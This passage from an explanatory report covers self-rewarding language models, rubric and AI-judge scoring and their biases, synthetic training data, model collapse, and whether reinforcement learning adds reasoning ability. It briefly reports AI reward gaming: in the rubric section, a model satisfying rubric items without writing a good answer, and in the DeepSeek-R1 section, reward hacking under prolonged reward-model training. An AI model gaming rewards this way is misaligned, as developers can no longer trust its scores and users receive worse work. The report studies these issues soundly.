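3. The same model scores every answer out of 5, three times, and the software averages the scores.
4. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
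5. The model trains on the pairs.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

−log σ( β log[ π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − β log[ π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] )

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from the start of the round. The formula is the reward model's loss from RLHF, but each answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π_ref. Both answers' ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

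Yuan and colleagues tested the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its win rate rose from 9.94% before the two rounds to 15.38% after the first and 20.44% after the second. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%, although it saw no new examples of grading.

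The average answer became 2.3 times as long over the same two rounds, which Yuan's team says may explain part of the gain. In a blind test on 50 requests, the researchers themselves also increasingly preferred the later versions to a model trained only on the human replies. Maths and logical reasoning improved little or not at all, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics.

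The human seed data may matter a great deal. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the self-rewarding method on Qwen3-8B without it. The model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score fell slightly after training, from 52.37% to 51.29%. This isn't a clean test of the seed data, because Qwen3-8B is a newer model that had already learned to follow instructions.

Their own method, SERL, raised the score to 59.90%. The model writes four answers to a request and compares every pair four times. An answer earns reward for each comparison it wins. The model also earns reward as a judge when a verdict agrees with the overall ranking, and loses reward when it doesn't. Rewarding agreement resembles majority voting on maths answers and has a similar weakness, because verdicts that all share a mistaken preference will look consistent.

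### Rubrics

A rubric is a marking scheme that splits quality into items a judge can score one by one. Yuan and colleagues used a general rubric that gives an answer up to five points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question and a third for being useful. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written from an assistant's perspective, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous.

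Developers can also write a rubric for a single request. Suppose a tenant wants a letter asking a landlord to repair the heating, and a model writes two drafts:

| Item | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what is broken and since when | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks for a repair by a definite date | 3 | No | Yes |
| Stays polite | 1 | Yes | No |
| Has fewer than 200 words | 1 | Yes | Yes |
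| **Reward** | | **5/8 = 0.625** | **7/8 = 0.875** |

The reward is the total weight of the items a draft satisfies, divided by the total weight of all items. Whoever set these weights judged that a deadline matters more than politeness. GRPO can use these rewards just as it uses a verifier's, so it would make draft B more probable. If every item had the same weight, both drafts would score 0.75 and the comparison would provide no training signal.

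Splitting the question into rubric items helps because a judge can answer "does the letter give a date?" more reliably than "is this a good letter?", and a developer can see why a draft lost marks. But training does not reward anything the rubric leaves out, and the model can learn to satisfy the items without writing a good letter. In a specialised field such as medicine, someone may also have to pay an expert to write the items.

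The wording of a rubric can matter as much as its content. Before the self-rewarding rounds, and without the grading examples, Yuan's model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when it scored responses on a five-point scale by adding up points, but on only 26.6% when it used another five-point scale and chose one of five descriptions of quality. Random choices would agree on about 50%, so the second scale probably produced many ties.

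### Position, length and self-preference

AI judges also respond to features unrelated to quality. A judge with position bias favours an answer because it comes first or second in the prompt, and a judge with length bias favours longer answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a well-known judge prompt with instructions to ignore order, length and the names of the assistants. Such instructions don't guarantee that the judge will ignore these features, and DeepSeek built its precautions into the data instead.

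To train R1 on general requests, DeepSeek used a reward model for helpfulness, trained on labels from its earlier model DeepSeek-V3. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes, V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and the verdicts were averaged. DeepSeek kept a pair only if the scores differed by more than 1, which left 66,000 pairs. The requests came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data.

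Suppose, for example, that two answers are equally good, but the judge gives whichever comes first an extra 1.5 points. A single judgement would always produce a gap of 1.5, so the pair would pass the filter with an arbitrary winner. With four judgements in random order, the average gap is 1.5 if the same answer comes first every time, 0.75 if the split is three to one, and 0 if it is two to two. Only the first case passes, and its probability is one in eight. SERL instead puts each answer first in exactly half of the comparisons, so the extra points always cancel out.

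To reduce length bias, DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset as a whole. V3 could still choose a worse answer because it was longer, but the reward model could not learn from the dataset that longer answers usually win. SERL compares only answers whose lengths differ by less than about 20%, and gives a winning answer more credit if it is the shorter of the two. Length still has a large effect on test scores. SERL's model won 69.88% of its AlpacaEval comparisons before the adjustment for length and 59.90% after it.

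R1's developers used the helpfulness and safety reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing or writing like it, is harder to remove. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't help, because a model's style is the same in either position. Self-preference is also hard to measure, because the judge's own answers may be better. A researcher would have to check whether the judge picks its own answers more often than independent judges do on the same pairs.

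The bias can affect the final test as well as the training. For example, G-Zero used a large Qwen model to compare a smaller Qwen model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Any preference for Qwen's style would raise the smaller model's score both before and after training, so the change in score is more trustworthy than either score.

### When the judge is a small model

An argument for self-judging is that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, tested this by asking models to write a sentence that used several given words, such as "dog", "frisbee" and "catch". The same models then answered yes or no to whether each sentence had used the words correctly. The judging was more accurate than the writing at all three sizes:

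| Model size | Good sentences (%) | Correct judgements (%) | Correct if the judge always gave the commoner answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 million parameters | 27 | 42 | 73 |
| 3 billion | 39 | 54 | 61 |
| 11 billion | 60 | 66 | 60 |

The last column, which is derived from the first, makes the result much less impressive. The smallest model wrote bad sentences 73% of the time, so it would have been right more often if it had always answered "no". Only the largest model did better than giving the same answer every time. However, Pang and colleagues found that training small models on their own evaluations raised accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 31.23% to 37.09%, so even weak judgements can contain useful information.

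Choosing the better of two replies is also hard for small models. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, measured how often models agreed with the labels in three preference datasets, in per cent:

| Judge | Nectar | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 49.8 | 50.2 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
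| Llama 3.2, 3B | 66.7 | 54.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 85.0 | 63.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 89.9 | 71.2 | 47.2 |

The two smallest judges did no better than guessing (50%) on any dataset, and automatically improving the prompt for the smallest one made almost no difference. None of the models clearly beat guessing on HH-RLHF, which contains human preferences about helpfulness and harm. People agree with each other on only about 63% of those comparisons, so a perfect score isn't possible. GPT-4 supplied the labels for Nectar and UltraFeedback, so the high scores there show that larger models agree with another AI judge, not that they agree with people.

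The small models' internal activations contained more information than their verdicts. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a simple classifier on those activations using 500 labelled pairs, and it reached 57% to 62% on HH-RLHF. A few hundred human labels can therefore be more useful than a small model's verdicts on every pair. Galatolo and Beloucif also found signs that models aligned to mainstream preferences are poor judges for groups with different preferences.

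### Open-ended tasks from "zero data"

Two self-play systems from 2026 try to improve open-ended writing without supplied requests or labels. One of them, *G-Zero*, uses no judge. A proposer writes a request and a short hint, and a second model, the generator, answers the request with and without the hint. The generator then trains with DPO to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint, so that it learns to write such answers unaided.

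The proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the generator's view of its own unaided answer a, which is T tokens long:

δ = (1/T) Σ_t [ log π(a_t | q, a_<t) − log π(a_t | q, h, a_<t) ]

Here q is the request and h is the hint. If every token in the answer had a probability of 0.50 without the hint and 0.475 with it, δ would be about 0.05, which is typical of the pairs G-Zero used. An easy request should give a δ near zero, because the hint adds no information the generator lacks. The proposer loses reward for long hints and repetitive requests.

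However, δ measures only how much a hint changes the answer, and a misleading hint can change it as much as a good one. A very large δ can also mean that the hint gave the answer away. G-Zero therefore trains the generator only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, even though the proposer has just learned to make δ as large as possible.

The gains were modest. After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score rose from 24.12% to 27.86%. Qwen3-8B-Base's score fell from 8.94% to 8.47%, but the model improved on maths and on following instructions. The developers still chose which types of task the proposer should write. Their prompt lists emails, stories, travel plans and others, and limits maths and logic to about one request in six.

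*J-Zero* keeps a judge, which is a reward model, and trains it alongside the proposer and solver. Training the judge on its own scores could reinforce its biases, so J-Zero trains it on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's, since only the solver is trained to answer well. In the other, the proposer splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

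These assumptions were not always right. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the pairs independently, it preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's in 87.9% of cases at first and in about 66% later. It preferred the combined answer in 21.1% of cases in the first round, so most of the labels favoring that answer were probably wrong. That share passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

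J-Zero nevertheless improved Qwen3-4B-Base for ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. The average scores were:

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

J-Zero achieved about 60% of its gain on open-ended tasks, and over 80% of its gain on checkable ones, without training the judge. The judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model whose developers describe its preference data as the product of "human-AI synergy". J-Zero therefore used human preferences that R-Zero and G-Zero lacked, which makes "zero data" misleading and its comparison with them uneven.

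### AI feedback against human feedback

In direct comparisons, strong AI judges have often done about as well as people. *RLAIF*, by Lee and colleagues, used an off-the-shelf model to label pairs of answers. According to Pang and colleagues, its main result was that AI feedback performed comparably to human feedback on summarisation. Anthropic's later experiment with labels chosen for coherence had a similar result.

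Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare their assistants in conversation, collecting 10,274 judgements of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the assistants trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained with human feedback. However, the human-feedback assistants were at a disadvantage because their training labels came from workers who had been choosing the more harmless reply, which was often a refusal to engage. For the final test, Bai's team told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The AI judge's principles already suited this new goal, but the human labels had been collected under the old one. The result is therefore stronger evidence of how easily developers can change an AI judge's instructions than of whether people or models judge better.

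People set the standard in all of these tests. Yang and colleagues therefore count rubrics and AI judges as human-grounded evaluation, and caution that a judge's scores are only proxies for what developers want. People decide which requests to include, what counts as harm, how to weigh one rubric item against another, and which model is a good enough judge. When fewer people make these choices, it matters more whose values they express. In *Constitutional AI*, each of the 16 principles guided about 11,400 labels on average, so one badly worded principle could affect far more of the training data than one careless rater could.

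## Training on text that models or programs wrote

In the first stage of Constitutional AI, the assistant learned from replies that a model had rewritten. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on post-training, defines such synthetic data as any training data that another AI model at least partly generated. Some researchers also train models on the output of ordinary programs.

Developers make synthetic text mainly by generating instructions from a few examples, keeping a model's own correct solutions, collecting a stronger model's outputs, or rewriting web text for pretraining. Each method gets its human information from a different source.

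### Instructions from a few seeds

Self-Instruct, which Wang, Kordi and colleagues published in 2023, began with 175 tasks that people had written, each with an example response. GPT-3 read eight instructions at a time and wrote new ones, then wrote responses to them. Software threw out instructions that were too similar to earlier ones. After many rounds the team had about 52,000 instructions, which they used to fine-tune GPT-3 itself.

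The 175 tasks supplied the format and a rough idea of what people ask for. The rest, including any errors in the responses, came from GPT-3 and so from its pretraining text. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) used the same approach, but trained a smaller model from Meta on data written by an OpenAI model that had already learned from human feedback. Alpaca therefore absorbed some human preferences indirectly, although nobody rated its answers.

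### A model's own correct solutions

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, has a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers. Software keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, and the model trains on them before trying again. When the model fails a problem, it gets the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads there. The hint is removed before the model trains on that reasoning. People supply the problems and answers, while the model writes nearly all the reasoning.

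DeepSeek did something similar for R1. The model's later training used roughly 800,000 filtered samples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning examples. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept correct, readable ones. The other 200,000 samples covered tasks such as writing and factual questions, and many came from DeepSeek-V3's training data.

Showing a model the answer can make the text it writes less useful for training. Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, describes an earlier experiment in which Qwen3-8B was trained on its own correct solutions. The model scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500 if it had written those solutions while looking at the answer and trying to reach it.

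Xu then taught a 2-billion-parameter model two invented rules about a fictional battery. The model wrote its training solutions, in one version from a rule sheet alone and in the other from the rule sheet and a worked solution. Both versions later answered 87.5% of new questions of the kind they had practised correctly. On questions that applied a rule twice in a row, the first version scored 58.3% and the second 23.6%. Checking final answers would not have revealed this difference. The texts written with a worked solution were shorter, and training longer on them narrowed the gap. In a repeat with newly written texts, the gap that remained after longer training was small enough to be due to chance.

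Filtered self-training can work with very few examples. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, gave Qwen3-14B 32 puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks after an unexpected change. The model used its thinking mode, and an independent program accepted a plan for 24 of the puzzles. Salas fine-tuned the same model on those 24 plans so that it would answer without thinking first. It then solved 57 of 80 new puzzles, compared with 1 before training and 30 in thinking mode. In eight repeats with different random seeds, it solved between 45 and 70. People had supplied the rules and the checker but no solutions.

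It's less clear how much the checker's choices mattered. In a first comparison on 160 puzzles, the model solved 102 after training on plans that the checker chose, 69 with plans that Qwen chose, and 55 with plans chosen only for correct format. Over eight more seeds, training on the checker's choices gave clearly better results than training on Qwen's in two cases, clearly worse results in one, and inconclusive results in five. Because 13 of the 24 puzzles had only one plan to choose from, the sets of plans overlapped heavily, and this experiment could easily miss a real benefit.

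### Copying a stronger model

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to reproduce a larger "teacher" model's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "sofa" a probability of 0.5 and "couch" 0.4, the student learns that both words fit, which it could not learn from a single sentence containing "sofa". Lambert notes that people now mostly use the word for training on text that a stronger model wrote.

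DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's 800,000 samples. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, much higher than the 47.0% the same base model reached through reinforcement learning alone.

However, a student that has read only its teacher's text may not know how to recover from its own mistakes, because the teacher rarely makes them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token:

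A_t = log π_T(a_t | s_t) − log π_S(a_t | s_t)

Here a_t is the token the student generated, s_t is the question and the text so far, and π_T and π_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.10. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. The teacher can therefore correct a single bad step, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

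A 2011 analysis of imitation learning helps explain the benefit. A student's total error can grow with the square of the answer's length if it trains only on the teacher's examples, but grows only in proportion to the length if the teacher corrects the student's own attempts. Lambert treats this result as an analogy for language models, because the analysis counts wrong actions while distillation compares probabilities.

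As with Alpaca, the human information in distilled text comes from the teacher's pretraining text and from any demonstrations or ratings used to train it. A student can also pick up traits of the teacher that nobody can see in the text.

### Rewriting web text

The fourth practice starts with documents that people wrote. Suppose a web page says that work on a bridge began in 1924 and that the bridge opened in 1932. A model can turn the page into an encyclopedia entry, a dialogue or a question about how long the work took. The training data then contains the same facts in several forms, instead of one sentence repeated several times.

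*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of using a model to rewrite human text, all meant to get more learning out of a fixed amount of it. Some connect facts within a small collection or across separate documents, and others add reasoning that the author left unstated. The facts still come from the original authors, except where the rewriting model makes a mistake or adds something it learned elsewhere.

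### How much recent models rely on synthetic text

Lambert gives approximate sizes for three well-known open datasets for post-training. The last column follows from the other two.

| Dataset | Prompts | Tokens | Tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million | 190 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 1 million | 500 million | 500 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion | 8,300 |

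The number of prompts barely grew between 2024 and 2025, but the text per prompt became about 17 times as long because OpenThoughts 3 consists of reasoning. Few people would write thousands of words of reasoning for each of a million problems.

Some companies also train several specialist teachers and distil them into one final model, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) and Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2-Flash (2025). A developer without a stronger teacher can use hints instead, as G-Zero does. When Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 from the open model Kimi K2.5, a judge checked the model's work for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. The model then learned to write the hinted version without the hint.

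Lambert thinks synthetic text has largely replaced human-written text for instruction data, since distillation produces better examples than most human writers can at scale. But the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and benchmarks still need people to establish the right answers.

### Model collapse

When a model trains on another model's output, its training data is only a sample of what the first model could have written, and rare content can be missing from that sample by chance. If a third model trains on the second model's output, more rare content disappears. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and accuracy model collapse. It involves a succession of models, unlike training collapse, in which a single model trains too long using agreement among its own answers, or its own confidence, as the training signal.

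A bell curve is simple enough to show the effect exactly. It has a mean and a variance, which measures its spread. Start with a variance of 1 and repeat these steps:

1. Draw 100 random numbers from the curve.
2. Calculate their mean, and their average squared distance from that mean.
3. Use these two results as the mean and variance of a new curve, and discard the old numbers.

The second step slightly underestimates the spread, because any 100 numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. For n numbers, the expected result is (n − 1)/n times the true variance, a standard formula that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, recover in their analysis. With n = 100, the variance therefore falls by an average of 1% per generation:

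expected variance after k generations = 0.99^k

This gives 0.90 after 10 generations, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500. By then, nearly all the numbers are almost identical.

Statisticians often correct the bias by dividing the total squared distance by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance at 1. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero. Random gains and losses multiply, so a 20% loss followed by a 20% gain leaves 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of the original variance. The variance shrinks in most runs but grows enough in a few to keep the average at 1.

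The same paper suggests that collapse is slow when each generation draws a large sample. For the bell curve, the number of generations it takes is roughly proportional to the sample size. Suresh and colleagues also analyse a very simple language model that learns only how often each word occurs. A word that appears λ times in the original text has at least this chance of surviving k generations:

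1 − e^(−λ/k)

After 100 generations, a word that appeared 10 times has at least about a 10% chance of surviving, and one that appeared 1,000 times has more than a 99.99% chance.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the first prominent demonstration of model collapse in a real language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model, and so on. They measured perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

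When later generations of models trained on none of the original text, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. The models increasingly produced text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some errors that it would never have produced. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so part of the lost variety may come from that choice.

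### Keeping the original data

Shumailov's harsher test discarded the old data at every step, whereas developers usually add new data to what they have. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two approaches using small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Errors grew over the generations when synthetic stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the synthetic stories were added to it. Replacing the old data with ever-larger synthetic sets only slowed the decline, so keeping the original stories mattered as well as the amount of data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, which suggests that the starting data doesn't have to be human to have this stabilising effect.

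Gerstgrasser's team also explain the difference mathematically for linear models. If new data replace old, each generation adds about the same amount of squared error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, generation i supplies only 1/i of the pool and shifts the result by about 1/i of its own error. The squared errors then add up in proportion to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.64. A bound that Turgeman and Tirer prove gives a similar result for the bell curve. If the first 100 numbers stay in the pool and every later generation adds to them, the expected variance never falls below 98% of its original value.

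This protects the model from getting much worse, but correcting the errors in the first sample takes fresh real data. Turgeman and Tirer show that the fitted curve converges to the true one if any fixed share of each new batch is real, even if nobody can tell which data are real. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, learning is about as fast as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor, but above half it slows down. Under their model, halving the squared error of the mean takes about 32 times as much data when 90% of it is synthetic, compared with twice as much when all of it is real.

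Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it, whereas Lambert calls it "an outdated worry" and says it mainly affects unfiltered loops with a single model. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed only if its errors keep growing without limit. In one of their tests, an image model that accumulated data still drew varied faces but stopped drawing glasses and other accessories. This model had not collapsed by their definition, though a user who needed those details might say it had.

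### Filtering synthetic text

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a person or a better model filters out the bad samples. They trained an image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degraded severely without the filter, but with it they became sharp enough to look comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real pictures.

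The extra knowledge came from the verifier, which also limits how far the model can improve. Yi's team prove for linear regression that repeated filtering pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. Suppose the true slope of a line is 2.0, the verifier's estimate is 2.2 and the model starts at 1.5. Training moves the model towards 2.2, so it becomes more accurate until it reaches 2.0 and less accurate after that. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the model moves, but the model still ends up at 2.2.

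A good verifier is therefore very valuable. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data worked better than unverified synthetic data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. But a filter can also reduce variety. Yi and colleagues describe a theoretical study in which repeatedly keeping only the highest-reward samples eventually led to a model that produced only such samples.

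### Pretraining without natural data

All of these methods involve a model that has learned from human text. Cowsik and colleagues instead started with two small models whose parameters were random, so neither had learned any language. One model, the generator, wrote short programs. A computer ran them, and the other model, the learner, trained to predict their output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time.

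The programs use a language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. Any string of these symbols runs without an error, and the language can in principle express anything a computer can calculate. One program prints 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on, and another prints 1, 3, 9, 27, 81.

The generator needs a reward for writing useful programs. Cowsik's team first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but random bytes are hard to predict and teach nothing. They instead look at the change that each output would make to the learner's parameters:

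reward = | ⟨ g, P ⊙ d ⟩ |

Here g is the gradient, which gives the direction and size of that change. The vector d is the change in the learner's parameters since the midpoint of its training so far, and P scales each parameter as the training algorithm does. The reward is high if the new change points in the same direction as recent learning. Suppose there are only two parameters, P is 1 and d is (1, 0). An output with gradient (0.5, 0.1) gets a reward of 0.5, while noise with gradient (0, 0.9) gets 0. An output that the learner already predicts well also gets almost no reward, because its gradient is close to zero.

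The researchers then tested the learner on natural data it had never trained on. Its loss fell predictably with the amount of computation C:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−b)

E is a floor that more computation cannot lower, and b measures how quickly the loss approaches it. They compared b with published values for models trained directly on each kind of data:

| Test data | b with self-play | b with ordinary training |
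|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small photographs | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

With b = 0.123, ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Cowsik and colleagues' theory implies a higher floor for self-play, so a higher b does not mean better predictions. The researchers never trained the models on natural data, but they used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, which may make the results on those two look better than they should.

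A learner trained on random programs improved much more slowly than one trained on programs from a generator that had learned to write useful ones in the same language. The team found arithmetic sequences among 164 million random programs, but no geometric or Fibonacci sequences, both of which the generator had found within 512 rounds. Compared with self-play, text from artificial grammars, which people had designed to resemble the structure of language, worked better on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

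Self-play also sped up later training on natural data. A model that started from the trained learner instead of random parameters finished training with 28% fewer image tokens and 35% fewer audio tokens, though the difference in loss had become much smaller by the end. These savings don't account for the self-play itself.

All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so nobody knows whether the method would help at the size of a commercial chatbot. Another limit applies at any size. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns found in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, from "contingent information", which is specific to a particular world. More self-play can supply the patterns, but the researchers stress in Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) that it cannot teach a model facts about the real world. For example, a program that prints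 every number from 1 to 2,000 gives the learner no reason to connect 1932 with the opening of a bridge.

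## Whether these methods add ability or bring out what was there

A model's score can rise in training because the model has learned to solve new problems, or because it now reliably gives correct answers that it used to give only occasionally. Researchers disagree about which reinforcement learning mostly does. The answer affects claims of learning from zero data, because if the base model could already produce the solutions, they came largely from the human text used in pretraining.

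A language model gives every string of text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any solution by chance. To test whether training adds ability, researchers therefore limit the number of attempts, often to 256 per problem, and check whether the trained model solves problems that the base model does not.

### One attempt and many

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

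pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has only two problems, A and B, and training changes the model as follows:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving A in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| **pass@1** | 16% | 45% |
| **pass@8** | 55% | 50% |
| **pass@256** | 99.7% | 50% |

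The trained model is almost three times as good as the original with one attempt, but it solves half as many problems with 256 attempts because it no longer produces the rare correct answer to B. Training can produce this pattern by making a model's most likely answers even more likely.

A large k also gives more chances for a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. A careful comparison therefore has to check some of the reasoning as well as the answers.

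### Base models catch up

The dispute took its present form with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions trained on verifiable rewards. On maths benchmarks, the trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Tests of coding and visual reasoning showed similar trends.

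In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. Yue's team also measured, on only two problems, how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. They were about as probable as the base model's own most typical answers.

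Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the base model could solve, those it got right less than 5% of the time. There were 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer had sound reasoning.

Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored well above its base model however many attempts the two were allowed per problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation from a teacher model can add new ways of reasoning, whereas the reinforcement learning they tested only made the base model use its existing ones more often.

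Later work supports this for short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that uses extra computation, but no training, to choose answers from a base model. Its single answers were nearly as accurate as a GRPO-trained model's on the kinds of problem used in that training, and sometimes more accurate on other kinds.

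### Evidence for new solutions

A fall in average pass@256 can hide some new solutions. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that ordinary training spends most of its effort where pass@256 cannot improve. If a model gets one of eight attempts right, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 0.999999999999999

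More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't raise this number. It can also make the model's answers less varied, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems. Chen's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

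During this training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. Some of these changes must be due to chance. A model with a 0.2% success rate fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time, so a problem can appear to become solvable even without training. A second experiment provides stronger evidence that training can add ability. When Chen's team trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

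In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models, while their method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, a teacher supplied worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, before reinforcement learning. Very little outside help was enough to extend what the models could solve, but the result still fits Yue's view that new solution methods come from a teacher.

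ProRL, which ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, is the best-known reply to Yue. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL extended what a model could solve mainly on tasks where the base model had done badly, such as puzzles with shapes made of letters. The paper also reports that training in stages brought a model to a perfect score on one family of synthetic problems designed to require an unfamiliar strategy.

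The clearest evidence comes from a small artificial setting in which researchers know everything the model was trained on. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model from scratch on rules for replacing strings of letters. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for ending on the right letter in the right format, whatever steps it took.

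The researchers limited answers to 256 tokens, which made the step-by-step route too long for the harder problems. On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and reused them on other problems. Training on the model's own successful answers worked faster at first but then stalled, because the model also copied invalid steps from those answers. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps that are common in failures.

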